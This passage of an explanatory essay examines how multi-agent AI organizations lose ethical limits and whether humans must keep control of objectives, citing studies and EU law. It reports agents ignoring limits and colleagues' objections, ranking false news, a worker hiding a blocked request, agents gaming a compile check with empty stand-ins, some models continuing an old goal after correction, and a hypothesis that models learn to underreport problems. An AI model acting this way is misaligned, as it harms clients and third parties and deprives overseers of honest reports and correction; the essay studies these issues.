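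An objective includes limits on how it is pursued as well as a goal. The bank's commercial goal survived delegation very well, and the organization arguably served it better than the single agent did, but the limits that the single agent had observed disappeared.

### Where the limits went

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that much of the loss began when a manager agent split the job. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, but agents given narrow tasks, such as searching the web or forecasting revenue, did them without considering ethics. Worker agents tended to ignore limits that the manager hadn't written into their tasks. An agent working alone saw the whole request and almost always considered the ethics explicitly.

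Some agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and later left them out of the conversation. Other agents added warnings or compliance language to an unethical plan that a single agent would have refused. An agent trained to be helpful may treat a colleague's proposal as a request for help, and small accommodations can add up to a plan that no agent would have written alone.

The news task shows how a limit can be lost without anyone opposing it. The brief limited false stories to less than 5% of the top 50. In one run, the organization's documentation repeated the aim of keeping misinformation down, but another agent wrote ranking code that moved stories up if they looked false. False stories took 88% of the places, and the list drew 4.1 million views. A single agent with the same brief built in a penalty for misinformation. Its list had 20% false stories, still over the limit,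 and drew 2.7 million views. The organization's result looks more like a bug than a decision to profit from false news, and Shen and colleagues accept that ordinary failures of capability can also cause ethical ones.

The software team's review step could have caught this sort of contradiction, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, an agent invented a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking to approve it. The ranking agent had developed a more balanced method, yet it approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer's presence may make everyone less careful, because each agent assumes that another is responsible for the limits. This evidence comes from transcripts, not from an experiment that added or removed reviewers.

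A reviewer can catch a missing limit only if it knows the limit and is assigned to check it. In the Bun port, the original program defined what the new code had to do. The equivalent for a loan proposal is the original request and its limits, which a reviewer doesn't have if it sees only one agent's subtask.

Information also gets lost on the way back from worker to orchestrator. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, an orchestrator assigned a worker to get growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked the worker, but the worker didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. If an orchestrator gets no sign that a subgoal is out of reach, it can't change the plan or check with the stakeholder whether another source would do.

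### How far the result extends

Since AI judges supplied most of the ethics scores, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters had to judge what a proposal would do if a company carried it out, so cautious wording did not raise the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave organizations 0.38 on average and single agents 0.72. The AI judges gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. The gap was somewhat smaller with human raters but still large. The raters were online workers, not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how closely two raters would have agreed.

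Across 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, the organizational structure and the number of connections made little difference compared with the agents' prompts, especially whether some prompts told agents to disregard ethics.

The results depended heavily on the model. The table shows the organization's average score minus the single agent's for Claude Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

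| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and organizations almost closed in the consultancy and in sepsis treatment, and the organization's business advantage disappeared too. Much of that advantage had apparently come from doing things a single agent wouldn't do. On news recommendations, Opus 4.5 made single agents and organizations more careful by about the same amount, so the gap remained. Better training of individual models can evidently fix the problem on some tasks but not others.

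Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models had no overall gap, but this isn't reassuring, because single agents running on GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, and GPT-5-Mini's organizations often failed to send their emails in the right format.

Shen and colleagues say that other applications or designs could make teams more careful than single agents, and that enforcement actions are an imperfect guide to what is wrong. They claim only that the gap exists for some models, which is enough to justify testing an organization separately from its members. Their shorter account uses "Can Be" in its title, which fits this evidence better than the "Are" in the paper's title. All five models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison with the leading models of late 2026.

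### Keeping agents on course

The simplest remedy is to repeat the exact objective and its limits wherever an agent might otherwise lose them, which includes the summary after compaction, each worker's instructions and the reviewer's brief. But an orchestrator can't just copy every rule to every worker, because Chen cites research in which coding agents broke more constraints as requirements accumulated. The orchestrator has to judge which limits a subtask could affect, and it could easily miss, for example, that a request for the ten largest costs may involve salaries.

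Another option is to have an agent watch the work and intervene when it goes off course. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Shen, Gong and colleagues (not the team that studied AI organizations) trained a supervisor to do this. After each step, the supervisor quickly estimates, yes or no, whether stepping in would affect the result. If it probably would, the supervisor reasons at more length and writes guidance for the agent doing the work.

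Training started from points partway through earlier runs. At each point, the supervisor tried several interventions, and the agents finished the job after each one and with no intervention. Reinforcement learning then favoured the interventions that led to better final answers. The agents doing the work didn't change, so the supervisor could later guide models it hadn't trained with.

The trained supervisor raised a single agent's average score on seven sets of search questions from 42.7 to 49.4, a gain of 6.66 points, while intervening about once per question. Scores ranged from 0 to 100 and measured how closely an answer matched the correct one. An untrained supervisor raised the average by 1.84 points. Equally trained agents that only planned beforehand or only checked afterward raised it by about 3 and 2 points, respectively, which suggests that correction works better during the task.

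Teams were harder to steer. With five agents in fixed roles, the supervisor saw only what the agents passed to one another, and could add a note or send the work back. An untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.14 points and increased the number of turns per question from 9.2 to 24.1. The trained supervisor raised the score by 5.34 points. The untrained supervisor's result agrees with Manager Agent Gym's finding that intervening can do harm.

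"Drift" in these experiments mostly meant wasted effort. For example, a searcher kept investigating a film after finding the actress it needed, and a verifier kept rejecting correct answers because its role was to be strict. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the main tests. Nobody has shown that such a supervisor would protect an ethical limit or a client's unstated wish. Its training depended on questions with known answers, and a proposal for a bank has no known correct answer to score it against. If the score rewarded only profit, a trained supervisor might steer an organization away from its ethical limits more efficiently.

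### When the objective should change

Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may lack corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction or shutdown from the people in charge. In one of their experiments, an agent pursued profits for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to require lower emissions. They didn't announce the change, and the emails and news now favoured profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, although both had resisted drift almost perfectly in the original test. They may not have detected the new prompt, or they may have given more weight to their own record.

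In another test, the system prompt required the model to pursue profits, and a user message immediately after it asked for lower emissions. GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. That version of Claude accepted an explicit request to change its goal but missed an unannounced edit to its instructions. A stakeholder who changes the objective should probably tell the agent explicitly, not just correct the original document.

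Whether the agent was right to follow the user depends on who the user is. Ignoring a message from the client is disobedience, but following one from a colleague with no authority over the fund is drift. Claudius got this wrong in Project Vend when it accepted a customer's account of who its chief executive was. To resist pressure and accept correction, an agent must know who may revise the objective, and there are arguments for reserving that right for people.

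Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group of agents need not be corrigible even if every member is. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that many agents in a July test at OpenAI had jointly pursued an aim that nobody had assigned to them. Even in a well-behaved group, a correction has to reach every agent still working from the old objective. For example, if a client changes the purpose of the report halfway through one of Anthropic's dynamic workflows, hundreds of agents may keep working toward the old purpose until the run ends.

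## Must humans keep control of the objectives?

An agent can tell a legitimate change of objective from drift only if somebody has decided who may change the objective. Many researchers and lawmakers would give that right only to people. They may be making any of three claims, and an argument for one often gives little support to the others.

| Claim | In the quarterly report | An arrangement that would break it |
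|---|---|---|
| People must set the objective at the start | The client asks for an account of where the business stands | An AI manager decides by itself that the client needs a report |
| People must be able to revise it throughout | On Wednesday, the client asks for a warning about cash instead | The client can't change anything until the report arrives |
| People must keep that power for good | The client keeps it however well the AI manager performs | After fifty good reports, the AI manager may change the purpose without asking |

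A weaker version of the last claim would let AI systems revise objectives once they have earned enough trust.

Setting the objective at the start is the easiest condition to meet, but it guarantees little human control. Stan reports that Andon Labs gave its shop manager Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. That left nearly everything else to Luna, which chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. Most of the dispute is therefore about revising the objective later, and how long people should keep the power to do so.

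### Objectives leave things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives people give AI systems with contracts. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, has gaps. The parties presumably don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Gaps arise because people can't foresee every circumstance, writing terms for all of them would cost too much, and a court couldn't verify some of the terms. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate later, when they know more.

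This is a good argument for being able to revise an objective throughout the work, and against relying on a careful choice at the start. More thought on Monday wouldn't have helped if nobody could have known about the falling cash then. But this doesn't settle who should do the revising. Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps for a third party with better information, such as a judge, to fill, and an AI manager might suit that role.

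Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns rewards only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its way, the robot knocks it over. A person hired for the same job walks around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom supply implied terms. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of one another, and most would probably avoid the vase too.

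The remaining cases are harder to learn about from reading. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to the people involved, so the right choice depends on them. Similarly, in Chen's experiments on shortened conversations, agents that lost their instructions mostly kept to general safety norms but broke rules specific to one organisation. The case for having humans revise an objective is strongest when only the stakeholder knows what it leaves out, and weak when any sensible person could fill the gap.

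One result from the same branch of economics can favor giving up human control. When a contract can't cover everything, joint profit is highest if the party whose decisions affect profit most has authority over the remaining decisions. If that party is the delegate, the principal may do best to sell it the firm. Selling works because the new owner keeps the profits and bears the losses, and so wants what makes the firm valuable. Owning the firm wouldn't necessarily give an AI manager that motive, even if it made nearly all the decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield equate selling the firm to an AI system with giving it the true human utility function, a complete account of what people value. If people could write that down, the problem of incomplete objectives wouldn't arise.

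### Learning what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence of what people want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) expresses this mathematically. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Let U be the action's value to the person, and suppose she allows the action only when U is positive. Then, with E standing for the expected value,

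E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of letting her decide, and the right side is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is higher. Letting her decide is never worse, because she blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

Real people also block good proposals and approve bad ones. Suppose an AI manager wants to change the purpose of the quarterly report. The change is right with probability p, in which case it gains the client G, and otherwise it costs her L. The client misjudges proposals of either kind with probability e. Asking her is better than acting without her when

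(1 − p) × (1 − e) × L > p × e × G

The left side is the expected loss the client prevents, and the right side is the expected gain she blocks. If G and L are equal, the condition reduces to e < 1 − p, so asking her helps only if she is wrong less often than the AI manager. If the manager is right 95% of the time and she misjudges 20% of proposals, asking her does more harm than good unless a wrong change loses more than 4.75 times what a right one gains.

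Russell's argument therefore supports letting humans revise the objectives while the system is unreliable or a mistake would be very harmful. It doesn't support permanent human control over everything, since a system can become reliable enough that the argument no longer applies. People's preferences also change, so the system has to keep learning about them, but it could do some of this by watching people, without giving anyone the power to overrule it.

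Some researchers think AI systems could infer what people want better than people can state it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced methods for inferring goals from behavior. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) went much further and proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Inferring goals from behavior is plausible for everyday work. Many clients couldn't put numbers on how they weigh speed against quality, but their reactions to the last ten reports might show it.

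Behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want, though. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention research suggesting that maximising clicks on a social network may damage users' engagement in the long run. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a system can't use behaviour alone to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. A client who never complains about late reports may be patient or too busy to complain. Russell adds that a system can make its predictions more accurate by changing the person, as when a recommendation program steers users towards more predictable tastes.

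Even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle who has authority. If a pollster could predict every vote, most people would still want an election, partly because voters can change their minds and partly because they more readily accept a result they took part in. A client may not care about this when the decision is what a quarterly report is for, but she probably would if it were whether to close a branch, and so would the people who work there.

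### Who answers for harm

An AI manager can't go to prison or pay damages, so a person or a company has to answer for what it does. People often treat this as a reason to keep a human in charge. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how that human can end up taking the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

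One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They received much of the blame, although automation had left them few chances to practise flying by hand at that altitude.

A court can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product that no employee was controlling, and it could treat the owner of an AI manager the same way. The need for accountability therefore gives little support to the claim that people must set or revise every objective. But a client who approves work without reading it takes on the blame without gaining any control. Accountability does support requiring that anyone who has to answer for the work have enough information and power to change it.

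### Risk, and influence that may not return

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They sort systems into five levels, from those where the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next to those where the model writes and runs new code. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared different warning systems and found that there was no attack.

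That example supports giving humans the power to interrupt a system before it does something irreversible, which is narrower than the power to choose its objective. Autonomy raises risk only if other things stay equal. Risk could fall if the supervisor being removed makes more mistakes than the system, as the inequality above shows. The people who caught the false alarm could consult warning systems besides the one that had failed, whereas a supervisor who sees only an AI manager's summary has no independent evidence.

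The best argument for keeping control permanently comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Firms and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over the work, institutions can neglect people and still function, and people lose the bargaining power to object. This can happen even if every AI system does as it is told. Each firm's decision to replace its managers may be sensible, but the combined effect is harmful. Losing economic influence can also weaken people's political influence, which makes the economic loss harder to reverse.

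Handing over control once AI systems have earned trust is riskier if the handover can't be undone. A firm can test an AI manager on a reversible job and take the job back if the results are bad. If the handover is permanent, people have to base the decision entirely on the system's record up to that point.

Still, the argument is about society as a whole. People could delegate large numbers of quarterly reports and stay in charge through ownership and legislation, or lose control despite approving every objective in every firm, if competition left each firm only one way to survive. So Kulveit and colleagues give a strong reason to preserve people's collective power to take authority back, but a weaker one to require human approval of each project. Their forecast is also uncertain, because workers displaced by earlier machines usually found other work and kept their political rights. Kulveit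 and colleagues reply that AI might be able to do the other work too.

### How well people supervise

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. The policies can also make matters worse, because a promise of human oversight lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm and make front-line staff responsible for catching its errors.

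*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of work, combining the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, a small but clear difference. When the person was better than the AI, working together improved on the person's result by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse by 0.54.

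The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI systems now outperform people at many more tasks, so the unfavourable case has probably become more common.

Most of these experiments tested decisions with a correct answer, such as whether an image was fake. An objective can't be correct independently of the people it serves. If a client wants a cautious report, an AI system may see better than she does that caution will cost her money, but it can't be more correct than she is about what to want. The results are therefore strong evidence against having people check every step, but weak evidence against having them choose the objective.

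Tang and colleagues similarly distinguish coordinating work from having authority over it. They suspect that combinations of people and AI did badly because people kept coordinating even when the AI was better at it. Their AI-led system still records which decisions need a person's approval, and they say that treating people as callable "tools" is a way of coordinating work and doesn't reduce human authority.

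### Speed and competition

Even an accurate supervisor takes time. Code reviewers already struggle to keep up with agents, and a firm that waits for approvals may lose business to one that doesn't. In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes companies with no human staff. A company can't copy its best human manager, but it could copy an AI manager with all its knowledge, put a copy in charge of every team, and combine what the copies learn. It would lose much less information between its top and bottom levels than a company staffed by people does.

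Copies of one model would also share its mistakes, which makes it harder for them to correct one another. But even if Patel is right that such companies could work and would beat their rivals, a company without employees can still have owners who decide that it should make shoes, or that it should stop. People can set and revise the objective even when all the work is automated.

How much human control slows the work depends on which decisions people keep for themselves. The port of Bun took 11 days. If every agent had stopped for an hour each day while people reconsidered the objective, the work would have taken about 4% longer, though the agents could probably have kept working during that hour. If a person had spent ten minutes approving each of the 1,448 translated files, the approvals alone would have taken about 240 hours, or six working weeks.

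Competition can still push people to change the objective. In the lending task that Shen and colleagues set, the more profitable plan involved targeting vulnerable borrowers. A bank that rules this out may struggle to compete with one that allows it, no matter how quickly its owners make decisions. Keeping people in charge of each bank's objective doesn't solve this problem, but a law that binds every bank can, because no bank then gains an advantage by dropping the limit.

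### What workable control needs

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on an economic model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to put a decision into effect. A client may have formal authority to change the report's purpose but no real authority, because she doesn't know about the falling cash.

A person has real authority only when they have few enough decisions to think about each one. A supervisor with an eight-hour day and 480 approvals has one minute for each, while one with ten approvals has 48 minutes. The inequality suggests that the supervisor should keep decisions where a mistake would do far more harm than success would do good, and decisions that depend on something only the stakeholder knows. For the quarterly report, these would include its purpose, whether a late report is better than an estimated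 figure, and anything that might disclose a salary, but not which spreadsheet to open first.

She also needs reports short enough to read. The agents that ported Bun wrote 690 million tokens, far too many for her to review in full. A useful report would fit on a page and give the current objective and its limits, any changes since the last report, the main doubts, and the decisions waiting for her. If the AI manager writes the page, she depends on its account, so some of her evidence should come from elsewhere, such as an automatic comparison with the ledger or a few files picked at random.

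In the Aghion–Tirole model, a delegate that expects its principal to interfere has less reason to gather information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system capable of strategy might similarly have a reason to withhold information that would help a person stop it. A less dramatic version could arise in ordinary training. If reporting problems leads to interruptions, and interrupted jobs score badly, a model may learn to report fewer problems.

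People must be able to stop every worker and leave the accounts in a usable state, since half-converted accounts may be worse than either the old ones or the new ones. They also need this power from the beginning. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a powerful system pursuing one objective may resist a replacement, so the people who design the first objective need to plan for changing it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control among the dangerous capabilities the company looks for in its most advanced models. The term refers to a model's ability to undermine human control until people can't reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

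How long a supervisor has to judge a request depends partly on what the AI manager does when nobody answers. It could continue with reversible work and hold back anything irreversible until it gets a reply. If it treats silence as approval for every request, then when a supervisor is ill for a day, all of that day's requests are approved without review.

An employer can test whether this oversight works by occasionally slipping in a proposal that the supervisor ought to reject. If she approves eight out of ten such proposals, her approval of the real ones is weak evidence that they are sound. Green similarly recommends that public agencies be required to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public would then review the case before the agency went ahead.

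A company can also write some of these conditions into the rules for its models. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft from September 2026 that Microsoft intends to use in developing its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

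That last rule would have helped in the Bun port, where agents were told to produce code that compiled and did so by filling it with empty stand-ins. An agent following Microsoft's draft should have reported that it couldn't do the task properly. But the draft covers only the model's behavior, so it can make a stop command more likely to work but can't give the person who might issue the command more time or fewer decisions. A written rule also isn't evidence that a model will follow it, and Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training before publishing it.

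These conditions also affect how an AI system could earn the right to revise objectives itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that its willingness to ask for human input might signal that its aims match the stakeholder's. A system loses little when she steps in if their aims match, but a lot if they differ. Counting its questions wouldn't be enough, because a system could ask often about matters where everyone agrees and act alone on the rest.

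A record of good decisions would be better evidence, but a useful one needs dozens of known outcomes. An AI manager that assigns hundreds of tasks a week can soon build such a record for that work. But a firm might change its main objective once in five years, so a rule that people keep control until AI systems have earned trust would in practice keep people in control of objectives for a very long time.

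### The law in December 2026

Two European Union laws bear directly on this question, the AI Act and a directive on platform work. Both were in force in early December 2026, but the AI Act's article on human oversight didn't apply yet, and most member states hadn't written the directive into national law. The AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of that article as amended in July 2026, covers high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

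The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the article's start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Annex III includes AI used in employment, according to the National Law Review. An AI manager that directs people could therefore fall under the article, while one that directs only other agents to write code probably wouldn't. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

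Article 14 of the AI Act mostly aims to make supervision possible by giving overseers the means to reject an output or stop a system. It doesn't require a person to set or reconsider the objective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, when a system's design and the circumstances of its use also cause people to rely on it too much. The paper also predicts that the requirement on awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce. A provider can warn an overseer about this bias, but the warning won't help much if her employer gives her only a minute per decision.

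The European Union's 2024 platform work directive protects people who find work through apps. Article 10 requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being". The directive also does more than the AI Act to give overseers real authority. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and these people must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers.

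Under Article 11, a platform must give a worker who loses an account written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, compensate her.

The directive doesn't specify how long the human has to spend on a decision. A person who confirms hundreds of account closures an hour might satisfy the wording of Article 10, though a worker could expose this by using her right to reasons and review. The directive also applies only to digital labour platforms, so it wouldn't cover a shop like Luna's even in Europe. Andon Labs voluntarily adopted a similar safeguard. It employs the staff directly, guarantees their pay and had people decide on the dismissal.

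*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Only four member states wrote the EU directive on gig work into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The four are apparently Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). In the other 23 countries, a courier whose account an algorithm closes still has to rely mainly on older rules, such as national employment law and the EU's general limits on fully automated decisions.
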